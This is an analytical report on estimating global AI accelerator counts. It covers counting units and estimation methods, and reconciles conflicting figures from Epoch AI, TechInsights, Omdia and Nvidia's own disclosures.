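# How many AI accelerators exist: comparing and reconciling independent estimates

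## What the estimates count and how they are made

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *What you need to know about AI chips*, which the research organisation Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. The number has to be estimated because no public register of accelerators exists and most designers report revenue rather than units.

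The gaps in disclosure differ by company, as Epoch AI explains in the methodology for its sales data. Nvidia reports quarterly revenue from "Compute", which also includes ordinary processors, some software and some cloud services. AMD combines its Instinct accelerators and server processors in one data-centre total. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so they appear in public accounts as part of Broadcom's AI revenue, which also includes other customers' chips and networking equipment. Amazon mostly uses its Trainium chips itself or rents them out, so it has no chip sales to report. The Chinese designer Cambricon is an exception. Its 2025 annual report gives 117,436 units sold, though that total includes small chips for devices outside data centres, which an estimator has to subtract. Nvidia and Amazon have also each occasionally disclosed a unit count, and those few disclosures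 are the best outside check on the estimates.

### What counts as one chip

Estimators define "accelerator" differently. Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, and it rounds its count of Nvidia's lower-grade L40 data-centre GPU down to zero. The research firm Omdia's forecast also covers reprogrammable chips used for AI and ordinary processors with built-in AI circuitry. A forecast by the market-research firm TrendForce, carried in I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments*, put mid-range and low-end products at over 32% of Nvidia's 2026 shipments. A count that includes them would be almost 50% larger than one limited to high-end products.

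Estimates can also count different units. Factories make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the think tank IAPS. Each piece cut from a wafer is a die. A package is the finished unit that the maker sells. It holds one or more dies alongside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory fast enough to keep the dies supplied with data. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two large dies, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has counted each die as a GPU. His 6 million Blackwell GPUs are therefore 3 million packages, as Epoch AI points out, and a server rack with 72 packages would contain 144 GPUs if counted the same way. Unless stated otherwise, "chip" here means a package.

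Packages are also very unequal. To add unlike chips together, estimators convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's ratio for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is 0.26, so a million of those count as 260,000 H100e. Two estimators can agree on the number of chips and still differ on H100e if they use different specifications for a chip, and the published specifications for Chinese chips vary.

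H100e is based on chips' advertised performance, which they may not reach in use. *TPUv7* (2025), by Patel, Xie and Nishball of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that even in tests designed to maximise throughput, Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100's) reached about 80% of its advertised peak, and AMD's MI300 series only 50% to 60-odd percent. Memory and the links between chips also matter, particularly for running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on an index that takes these into account, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. These differences don't affect a count of units, but they are a reason not to read an H100e total as a quantity of useful work.

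An estimate can also count chips at any of several stages. A chip is made once it leaves packaging, sold once the maker books the revenue, delivered once the customer has it, and running once somebody has installed it and switched it on. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, but some chips remain unsold. When the United States restricted exports of the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI converts into 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s as well at the end of that year. A count of chips made includes both inventories, but a count of chips sold excludes them until Nvidia sells them.

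Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Its cumulative total therefore includes every chip sold or delivered so far. The number of accelerators running at any moment is smaller, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

### Five routes to a count

The commonest route starts from money.

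units = accelerator revenue ÷ average selling price

Estimates based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. AMD, for example, said that its Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and reports put the price of its main product that year, the MI300X, at between $10,000 and $15,000. If AMD had sold only the MI300X, that revenue would represent about 330,000 to 500,000 chips. A real estimate also has to split the revenue among products with different prices. Where no price is public, as with the TPU, an estimator can calculate one from the cost of the parts and a guess at the supplier's profit margin.

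A second method estimates the number of accelerators from factory production. Nearly all high-end accelerators are made using CoWoS, a process in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins logic dies and memory in one package. The industry measures CoWoS volume in wafers per month.

units = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share that survive packaging

Losses in packaging are small; for the mature version of CoWoS, Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages are usable. The first term is harder to establish because TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity or each customer's share of it, so this method starts from a third party's estimate.

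Memory works in much the same way, because every chip model carries a known amount.

units = memory supplied ÷ memory per chip

The number of accelerators estimated from a given amount of memory depends heavily on which chips the memory went into. A million gigabytes is enough for 12,500 H100s, at 80 GB each, but about 3,500 of Nvidia's B300s, at 288 GB each. Manufacturers also tend to report memory sales in dollars, if they report them at all, so the calculation usually needs a price per gigabyte.

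Site-based estimates add up the chips at identified data centres, using satellite images, permits and company statements. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assembled public data on more than 500 systems worldwide. Since no list of sites is complete, estimating the total number of chips also requires accounting for the missing sites.

units = chips at identified sites ÷ share of the fleet at those sites

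*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) used this method for Amazon's Trainium2. The weak point is the share of the fleet assumed to be at known sites, which is often little better than a guess. A million chips at known sites implies a fleet of 2 million if those sites hold half of it, and 1.25 million if they hold 80%.

Electricity gives the last route.

units = electrical power ÷ power per chip

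When an estimate divides power capacity by power per chip, both figures must cover the same equipment. A modern accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a gigawatt supplied to the chips alone could run about a million of them. A data centre as a whole draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, because servers, networking and cooling need power too, so a one-gigawatt facility could run only about 500,000. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI converted those figures into chips using the power per GPU of common Nvidia servers, weighted by Nvidia's sales mix in each year, as described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

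### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI publishes the most information about its estimates. Anyone can download its sales table, read the method for each designer and, for Nvidia, AMD and Google, run the code. For example, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* includes a row for Nvidia's older A100 in early 2022, which lists 147,645 units (46,554 H100e), with 5th and 95th percentiles of 113,423 and 191,482. Epoch AI leaves many figures unrounded because they add up slightly better, not because they are precise to the last digit. Most of its 90% intervals, drawn from random simulations of the inputs, span about a factor of two. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It omits Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, and thinks all the omitted chips together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

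SemiAnalysis sells its counts in the *Accelerator & HBM Model*, an Excel workbook with quarterly shipments and prices for more than 85 products from 22 vendors. A newsletter subscription doesn't include it. The firm says it counts every product twice, once from factory and memory orders and once from shipments, and then reconciles the two. People who don't buy the workbook see only some of the figures. For example, Patel and colleagues split Anthropic's deal for a million TPUs into 400,000 that Broadcom would sell to Anthropic and 600,000 that Anthropic would rent from Google. For Trainium, Epoch AI had to measure the bars in an image of a SemiAnalysis chart, which gave growth rates but no totals.

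Most of the figures that the older market-research firms publish for free are in dollars. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026), a free summary, puts the 2025 market for AI processors and accelerators at $220 billion without a unit count. Omdia's press releases also give dollar figures without unit counts, and its free slides count servers and racks. Galabov (2026), in *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot*, forecasts that 71,000 racks of more than 100 kilowatts will ship in 2026, most of them Nvidia's 72-chip model. If all of them were that model, they would hold about 5.1 million chips. Some of Omdia's chip counts become public, but without the calculations behind them. For example, Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024, but Epoch AI could not tell how Omdia had divided that total between chip models.

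TrendForce follows the same pattern. The public highlights of its *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) include a figure of nearly 2.8 million AI servers shipped in 2026, but the projected split of CoWoS capacity between TSMC's clients is in the members' report. TrendForce's website also carries a news service that, by its own description, operates independently of the research team and collects reports from elsewhere. For instance, the CoWoS yield in *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) comes from a TSMC executive, via the Taiwanese press, and is not a TrendForce estimate.

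Banks and brokers write research notes for their clients, and journalists and other analysts pass on individual figures from them. JP Morgan estimates how many CoWoS wafers each chip designer uses, and Morgan Stanley has forecast Trainium production from the same kind of data. HSBC has estimated prices for Nvidia's racks, UBS has estimated Broadcom's profit margin, and Bernstein has estimated Huawei's output. The banks and brokers keep their models private, so an outsider can compare the results but usually cannot find out why they differ.

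### When agreement means something

Two estimates are independent if a mistake in one would not carry over into the other. Suppose a company earns $30 billion by selling accelerators at an average price of $30,000, so it has sold one million. If two analysts both divide that revenue by a price of $25,000 taken from the same article, they will both estimate 1.2 million, which is 20% too high.

Estimators commonly borrow from one another. Epoch AI takes price evidence for Nvidia's chips from SemiAnalysis and HSBC, and it consults UBS on Broadcom's margin. Its Huawei count combines other analysts' counts, including SemiAnalysis', so the Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis figures are not fully independent. Some shared inputs do no harm. For example, two analysts may both start from Nvidia's reported revenue, which is very probably right. Errors come from the price, the product mix and the customer shares.

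Relying on the same supply-chain report causes the same problem, but less visibly. Epoch AI cites estimates from JP Morgan, TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki, among others, as independent cross-checks on its packaging and memory figures. Epoch AI and SemiWiki both put Google's share of 2025 CoWoS demand at about 13%, but Epoch AI took its figures for total CoWoS capacity largely from SemiWiki. The match is still some evidence, because the TPU count came from elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence than a match between two separate measurements would be.

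A disclosure can also be a poor test of an estimate that has already been adjusted to it. Epoch AI raised some of its price ranges for Nvidia's Hopper chips partly because of Huang's disclosure of sales, so its estimate was bound to fit that disclosure better.

The first step in reconciling two counts is to compare their definitions. For 2024, Omdia reported $123 billion of GPUs and AI accelerators, while TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q2 2025* gives $142 billion for accelerators and AI processors together. It is unclear whether processors explain the $19 billion difference, because Omdia's forecast also covers some processors and neither free summary lists them separately. Counts can also cover different periods. Nvidia's fiscal 2025, for example, ended in January 2025, so most of it fell in calendar 2024.

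If the definitions match, the next step is to redo each calculation with the other estimate's price or share to see which input causes the gap. The last step is to compare the estimates with any disclosure by the maker. This is the strongest evidence available, but its definitions need checking too. For example, Amazon has said how many Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running, and Epoch AI had to choose one meaning before it could use the number.

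## Nvidia in 2023: why TechInsights counted three times as many chips

Two counts of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs for 2023 differ by a factor of almost three. TechInsights put Nvidia's shipments that year at 3.76 million, up from 2.64 million in 2022. With AMD's and Intel's GPUs included, the 2023 total was 3.85 million. The trade publication HPCwire made the figures public in June 2024, and Data Center Dynamics and others repeated them.

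Epoch AI's quarterly medians add up to only 1.29 million chips for the same calendar year: 889,000 H100s, 193,000 A100s, 116,000 H800s and 93,000 A800s. The H800 and A800 were versions of the H100 and A100 that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023.

Uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates can't explain a gap of 2.47 million chips. Even adding up its 95th percentiles for every chip and quarter gives a total of only 1.57 million, and that overstates the top of the range, because the estimates are unlikely to all be too low. Switching to Nvidia's fiscal year, which ends in January, would make little difference either, adding about 130,000 chips.

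Omdia's estimates from 2023 are much closer to Epoch AI's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, Omdia estimated third-quarter sales of nearly half a million A100s and H100s combined, although the headline mentions only the H100. The count probably includes the Chinese versions of both chips, because Omdia listed Tencent among the buyers of H100s. Epoch AI estimates about 400,000 sales of all four chips for July to September, and about 420,000 for Nvidia's fiscal quarter, August to October. Omdia's figure is therefore up to 25% higher, depending on which quarter it meant.

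The same article reports that Meta and Microsoft each bought 150,000 H100s, and that Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent each bought 50,000. These add up to 500,000, which would leave no room for other buyers or for A100s, so the purchases probably cover more than one quarter.

Omdia put Nvidia's second-quarter H100 shipments at 900 tons. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter* equates this with 300,000 units, or about 3 kg each. Epoch AI estimates 183,000 H100s and H800s for that quarter, which would weigh 900 tons at 4.9 kg each. Because a count by weight depends on the assumed weight per unit, the third-quarter figure is the better comparison.

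TechInsights' total for 2023 averages 940,000 GPUs a quarter, nearly twice Omdia's estimate for a single quarter late in the year. Growth was steep that year, so the average should be lower than the figure for a late quarter. The gap suggests that TechInsights counted more kinds of product.

### What $9,600 per GPU implies

The revenue that TechInsights reported alongside its count supports this. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024) gives that revenue as $36.2 billion, or about $9,600 for each of the 3.76 million GPUs. For 2023, Epoch AI assumes average prices of $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 and $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100. Since the average revenue per GPU is below even the lowest A100 price, the count has to include many cheaper products. In 2022 the average was lower still, at about $4,100 ($10.9 billion over 2.64 million units), even though the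 A100 was Nvidia's main AI chip for most of that year.

The estimators largely agree on Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's reported compute revenue, which was $38.9 billion for February 2023 to January 2024. The figure for calendar 2023 would be somewhat lower because sales were growing fast. Omdia estimated Nvidia's data-centre GPU revenue in 2023 at $34 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the 'kingmaker,' says analyst firm Omdia*. These figures probably all rest on Nvidia's accounts, so they aren't independent, but they show that the threefold gap comes from how each firm divides similar revenue among products.

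A rough calculation shows how the 3.76 million might split. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, its mix of flagship chips (the H100, the A100 and their Chinese versions) averages about $26,500. The Next Platform, a trade publication, expected prices for low-end data-centre cards to start at $1,500, with further steps at $2,500, $5,000 and above. If the cheaper cards in TechInsights' count had an average price of *p*, then:

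flagship chips = ($36.2 billion − 3.76 million × *p*) ÷ ($26,500 − *p*)

| Average price of cheaper cards | Flagship chips | Cheaper cards |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 1.22 million | 2.54 million |
| $2,500 | 1.12 million | 2.64 million |
| $5,000 | 0.81 million | 2.95 million |

The result also depends on the price of an H100. At $25,000, the middle row would show 1.33 million flagship chips. Either way, TechInsights' count is compatible with a flagship total close to Epoch AI's.

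The calculation also suggests that Epoch AI's flagship total may be slightly high, because Epoch AI assigns all of Nvidia's hardware revenue to flagship chips. Omdia's counts look higher still. Its figures for the second and third quarters and its forecast of over half a million for the fourth add up to about 1.3 million chips. Omdia's own $34 billion would cover that many chips at about $26,000 each, but would leave nothing for the first quarter or for any cheaper card.

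### Which cards the count probably includes

None of the press reports of TechInsights' count list the models in it, so we can only infer whether any particular card was counted. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* gives TechInsights' definition of the wider processor market, which covers every CPU, GPU and other processor designed for data centres. That definition is broad enough to include cheap cards but doesn't name any.

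The best evidence on what such a count would contain comes from a different model, by Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers, which The Next Platform used in early 2024 to estimate Nvidia's product mix. Rakers counted any GPU sold into a data centre for any purpose, including video encoding and virtual reality, so his total includes cards that use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. The Next Platform named the T4, L4 and A40 among them and thought that such cards made up most of Nvidia's unit shipments, while the chips with HBM brought in most of the revenue. It put the HBM chips at around a quarter of units in 2022, rising to around a third by 2027, and called this split a "wild guess". Epoch AI's counts are 29% of TechInsights' for 2022 and 34% for 2023, which is close to The Next Platform's guess but slightly higher.

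Server shipments also point to a large number of cheaper cards. TrendForce (2023) projected that about 1.18 million AI servers would ship that year. *AI server shipments to leap up in 2023* (Clarke) cites TrendForce figures that put Nvidia GPUs in 60% to 70% of AI servers, which implies 700,000 to 830,000 machines. At eight to a server, Epoch AI's 1.29 million flagship chips would fill only about 160,000 of them. If TechInsights' other 2.47 million GPUs went into the rest, each would hold about four. This split is approximate because some H100s and A100s went into smaller servers, but the projection still implies far more Nvidia servers than the flagship chips could have filled.

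The L40, which Epoch AI counts as zero, could account for only a small part of the gap. Epoch AI cites one analyst's forecast that Nvidia would sell $2 billion to $3 billion of L40s in 2023, which is 200,000 to 300,000 cards at an assumed $10,000 each. That revenue would have to come out of Epoch AI's H100 estimate, lowering it by 65,000 to 98,000 chips. The net increase would be about 135,000 to 200,000 units, or 5% to 8% of the gap. At $5,000 each, the L40 could account for up to a fifth of the gap, but that price is probably too low, since The Next Platform saw Dell offering the related L40S for $20,000. For $3 billion of sales to close the whole gap, the cards would have to average about $1,200, so most of the missing units are more likely to be cheaper cards such as the T4 and L4.

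The 3.76 million figure is therefore a poor starting point for estimating AI computing power, since treating every unit as an H100 would overstate the year's additions several times over. It may well be right, though, as a count of all the GPUs Nvidia sold into data centres.

### The $17.7 billion market

Another TechInsights summary appears to contradict the $36.2 billion in GPU revenue. *Data-Center AI Chip Market* values the whole data-centre AI chip market in 2023 at $17.7 billion, with 65% for Nvidia, 22% for Intel and 11% for AMD. Nvidia's share would be $11.5 billion, less than a third of the $36.2 billion.

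A narrower definition, limited to chips used for AI, doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gap. Omdia attributed 40% of Nvidia's data-centre GPU revenue in 2023, or $13.6 billion, to inference (running trained models), and that excludes chips used for training. Futurum Group, another research firm, put the market for GPUs used for AI in data centres at $28 billion.

Intel's and AMD's shares are also too large for accelerators alone. AMD's 11% would be $1.95 billion, but SemiAnalysis quoted AMD guidance of only about $400 million in data-centre GPU revenue for the fourth quarter, when its new MI300 chips were just starting to ship. The total probably includes ordinary CPUs, as TechInsights' later forecasts for "AI CPUs and accelerators" do. But including them makes the market larger, so it can't explain why Nvidia's part is so small.

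The figures fit better if the $17.7 billion covers one quarter. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for August to October 2023 was $14.5 billion. Compute made up 82% of data-centre revenue over that fiscal year, and at that share the quarter's compute revenue would be about $11.9 billion, close to the $11.5 billion in the summary. AMD's $1.95 billion is also compatible with a single quarter. The Next Platform's *How The “Antares” MI300 GPU Ramp Will Save AMD’s Datacenter Business* reports that AMD's whole data-centre division, including ordinary processors, took in $2.28 billion in the fourth quarter, up 42.8% from the third. That puts the third quarter at about $1.6 billion, so the $1.95 billion lies between the two quarters' totals.

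TechInsights publishes both quarterly and annual totals in this series, as the title of its *Data-Center AI Chip Market 2023 Year-End and Q4 2023 Update* indicates, so somebody could have labelled a quarterly total as an annual one. This is a guess, but the other figures don't suggest any definition of the annual market that fits both Nvidia and AMD. Until TechInsights explains the number, it is safer not to use it as a total for 2023.

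A third figure measures accelerators in paid cloud use. TechInsights' *Huge accelerator capacity headlines do not compute* estimates that public cloud providers used at least 878,000 accelerators in a year, probably 2023, based on the computing time that customers paid for. The estimate excludes idle chips and chips that the providers used for their own services, so it is a poor guide to how many chips Nvidia shipped.

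### What Nvidia's 98% share measures

Press reports of the TechInsights study often gave Nvidia a 98% share without making clear what it was a share of. The figure matches the unit counts, since Nvidia's 3.76 million GPUs were 97.7% of the 3.85 million total. Morales's *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023* discusses shipments, but its headline calls the 98% a share of revenue. Data Center Dynamics wrote only "market share".

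Wallstreetcn puts Nvidia's share at 98% of both units and revenue, and both figures could be right. If Nvidia's $36.2 billion was 98% of revenue, about $0.7 billion would be left for AMD and Intel, which is plausible given that AMD expected $400 million in the fourth quarter alone. But the reports don't include total revenue for all vendors, so only the unit share can be checked.

The reported counts for AMD and Intel are almost certainly wrong. Wallstreetcn gives 500,000 and 400,000 units, and Zuhair repeats them in *NVIDIA’s Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*. These add up to 900,000, but the 3.85 million total leaves only 90,000 after Nvidia's units. Each figure probably has an extra zero, because 50,000 and 40,000 would fit exactly.

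The 98% share also covers only GPUs. CRN reports that, for 2023, TechInsights counted 500,000 accelerators from the remaining companies and 2 million Google TPUs, about twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.02 million. On those figures, Nvidia shipped about 60% of the year's data-centre accelerators. By revenue, it had just over half the market for all data-centre processors, including CPUs.

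## Omdia's 2024 purchases by customer against Nvidia's own figures

Omdia estimated how many Nvidia Hopper chips each large customer bought in 2024. These included the H100, the H20 and the H200, which has more memory than the H100.

| Customer | Hopper chips bought in 2024, according to Omdia |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 |
| Tencent | about 230,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 |
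| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
| Oracle | about 125,000 |

Most of these figures come from a Financial Times article, reproduced as Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*. The figure for xAI and Tesla comes from Data Center Dynamics, and the one for Oracle comes from Epoch AI. The Oracle figure matches an article from The Register, reposted as *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, in which Omdia counts 163,000 GPUs at Oracle, 23% of them made by AMD. The same article reports that Nvidia's 12 largest customers together bought over two million Hopper chips. The figures in the table add up to 1.86 million, so the rest of the twelve bought at least 140,000.

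Omdia has disclosed little about its method. The Financial Times says in a single sentence that Omdia analyses companies' published capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain intelligence. Pastor's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia* adds only that the intelligence comes from vendors and sales channels. Omdia sells a Server Workload Tracker with shipments and spending by end user, but non-subscribers can read only the abstract. None of the public accounts explains how Omdia converts spending into chip counts or gives an error range.

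*Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) reported Omdia's 2024 figures on 19 December, so Omdia must have forecast the last weeks of the year or left them out. Nvidia declined to comment.

Omdia's 2024 figures are at least consistent with its earlier work. Microsoft's 485,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024 were more than triple its 2023 purchases, so it bought fewer than about 162,000 in 2023. Omdia's earlier figure of 150,000 H100s for Microsoft must therefore have covered most of its 2023 purchases.

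### What the other customers would have had to buy

Epoch AI's quarterly medians for 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 0.96 million H20s, or 3.63 million in all. If the 12 largest customers bought two million, all other customers bought about 1.6 million, or 45% of the total.

The table below separates the H20 from Nvidia's other chips, because American companies had no reason to buy a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China. It assumes that ByteDance and Tencent bought only H20s, which is probably close to the truth.

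| | Epoch AI's total | Omdia's named customers | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.67 million | 1.40 million | 1.27 million |
| H20 | 0.96 million | 0.46 million | 0.50 million |
| All | 3.63 million | 1.86 million | 1.78 million |

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, is the only other H100 buyer that has published a count. It reported that its fleet grew from 53,000 to 250,000 GPUs during 2024, and Epoch AI treats virtually all of the 197,000 added as Hoppers. That leaves almost 1.1 million chips for smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and firms buying for their own use. If each bought 10,000, there would have to be more than 100 such buyers.

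Nvidia's statements suggest that Omdia undercounted the chips bought by the largest cloud companies. Nvidia said that cloud providers accounted for roughly 45% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2024, and that large cloud providers accounted for about 50% in the quarter to January 2025. Epoch AI takes both statements to refer to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The 975,000 Hoppers that Omdia estimates those four bought would be worth about $27.5 billion at Epoch AI's average price of $28,200, or 27% of Nvidia's compute revenue for the fiscal year. Even if the four had also bought every Blackwell chip Nvidia sold by January, worth $11 billion, their share would reach only 38%.

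Omdia's estimate of the total spent with Nvidia looks about right. Omdia estimated that companies spent $229 billion on servers in 2024 and that 43% of it went to Nvidia. That is $98 billion, within 4% of the $102.3 billion in compute revenue that Nvidia reported for the year to January 2025. The match is weak evidence because Omdia may have fitted its total to Nvidia's accounts, but it suggests that the problem is how Omdia divided the chips among customers.

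Omdia's AMD counts leave a much smaller remainder. Omdia traced 327,000 MI300X chips to Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and the cloud company TensorWave. AMD's 2024 Instinct revenue would correspond to about 400,000 chips at $12,500 each, which leaves about 70,000 for other customers.

### Nvidia's chart for four cloud companies

In March 2025, Huang showed a chart that allows a more direct test. The slide (Nvidia, 2025) gives 1.3 million Hopper GPUs for 2024 and 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs "so far", both for the "Top 4 US CSPs" (cloud service providers). According to the keynote transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025), Huang named the four as Amazon, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, and described the Hopper figure as shipments. He left out Meta, AI start-ups and ordinary companies. Each Hopper package has one logic die, so the Hopper count is the same whether Nvidia counted dies or packages.

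Omdia's figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 850,000. For the total to reach 1.3 million, Oracle would have had to buy 450,000, almost as many as Microsoft. At $25,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for 2024, they would have cost $11.25 billion, but Oracle's entire capital spending that year was about $11 billion. Even at $20,000 each, they would have taken up four-fifths of that spending before Oracle paid for networking or the rest of the servers.

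With Omdia's own figure of 125,000 for Oracle, the four companies' purchases total 975,000 Hoppers, 325,000 (25%) fewer than Nvidia reported. Rounding could account for up to 50,000 of the difference. Delivery times may account for more, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, while Omdia may count the finished server when it reaches the cloud company. If Omdia's count ran one quarter behind, it would cover October 2023 to September 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of H100 and H200 sales is 10% lower for that period than for calendar 2024, which would be about 125,000 chips for the four companies.

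Omdia could also have underestimated Oracle by a smaller amount. If Oracle spent half of its 2024 capital budget on Hoppers at $25,000 each, it would have bought 220,000, or 95,000 more than Omdia estimated. Together with a one-quarter lag, that would explain about two-thirds of the gap. The remaining 100,000 or so would be chips that Omdia missed at Microsoft, Amazon or Google, but no public data shows which.

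Omdia's count for Meta may be low as well. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than the 224,000 Omdia later estimated. But Meta never confirmed that it bought that many, and it may have bought some of its 173,000 AMD chips in place of Hoppers.

Replacing Omdia's figure of 975,000 with Nvidia's 1.3 million reduces the number of H100s and H200s left for buyers other than the named customers and CoreWeave from almost 1.1 million to about 750,000, which is more plausible.

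Nvidia's figures also give a rough estimate of how many H100s and H200s it sold in 2024. About 13% of Nvidia's revenue came from China, so the cloud share, 45% to 50% of the total, was 52% to 57% of revenue outside China. If the four clouds received the same share of the chips, Nvidia sold 2.3 to 2.5 million of them.

The clouds also got slightly more chips for their money. Epoch AI corrects for this with a simple ratio, where *d* is the discount that the largest customers get and *h* is their share of the market:

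extra chips per dollar = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at about one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, the ratio is 1.03 to 1.06, which lowers the estimate to between 2.1 and 2.4 million. Epoch AI's median of 2.67 million is above that range, but the sum of its quarterly 5th percentiles, 2.28 million, is within it. This gives some reason to suspect that the median is somewhat high, but the calculation relies on revenue shares from only two quarters, so it does not replace the median.

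### The 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs

The chart's Blackwell figure covers the same four companies but counts dies instead of packages. A note on the slide reads "2-GPUs per Chip", so the 3.6 million GPUs are 1.8 million packages. The note is easy to miss, and elsewhere in the same deck Nvidia counts each package as one GPU, describing a rack with 72 packages as having 72 Blackwell GPUs.

The 3.6 million figure also counts orders. At a meeting the next day, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC Financial Analyst Q&A* (2025), the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said that 1.8 million Blackwell chips would be worth $50 billion to $70 billion, and asked whether the number combined shipments and orders. Huang replied that it was what the four companies had ordered so far. Cherney, Bajwa and Kachwala (2025) correctly reported the figure as orders in *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude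 Meta*, but Zuhair wrote in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year* that Nvidia had already shipped the GPUs.

Most of the chips were probably still on order. By the end of January, Nvidia had booked $11 billion of Blackwell revenue from all customers, enough to pay for about 260,000 to 330,000 chips at Epoch AI's prices. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies also cancelled or delayed at least some of their early orders for Blackwell racks because the racks overheated.

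The chart therefore overstates how fast purchases grew. Its bars show a 2.8-fold increase, but counted in packages the increase is 1.4-fold, and even that compares a full year of shipments with orders that Nvidia had yet to fill.

### How errors between customers cancel

Epoch AI calculates the total number of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's revenue, then divides that total among customers. It can therefore be fairly unsure who owns the chips without being equally unsure how many there are. For example, crediting Microsoft with 100,000 chips that Meta bought would make the counts for both companies wrong but would not change the world total.

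For example, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. A total based on Nvidia's revenue already includes these chips, but a breakdown by customer would assign them to the wrong owners.

Errors cancel less reliably when an estimator builds the total by adding up counts for each customer. For example, an estimator might count ten customers with 200,000 chips each, with a typical error of 20%, or 40,000 chips, in each count. If the errors are unrelated, the total is typically off by 40,000 × √10, or about 126,000 chips, which is about 6% of the total. But if the estimator has made the same mistake for every customer, the total is off by 20%.

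Capital spending, one of Omdia's inputs, can easily cause that kind of shared mistake. *Chart* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's revenue from them was $48.7 billion, or 26.8 cents per dollar spent, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. An analyst still using the older ratio would have estimated that revenue at $60.3 billion, 24% too high.

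Nvidia's own revenue split puts a firmer limit on such estimates. In a second article that day, Chen put Nvidia's data-centre revenue from customers other than the largest cloud operators at $40.3 billion, which means those operators accounted for 55% of the total. Any set of customer shares has to fit that split, but the split doesn't show how much of the 55% came from each of the five companies.

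Epoch AI estimates each customer's share of Nvidia's sales by requiring the shares to satisfy several constraints at once. For 2025, the shares had to agree with Nvidia's quarterly statements and keep spending by Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capital budgets. Because the shares must total 100%, evidence about one company also limits the others. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that Amazon or Google accounted for as much as 15% of Nvidia's sales, partly because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

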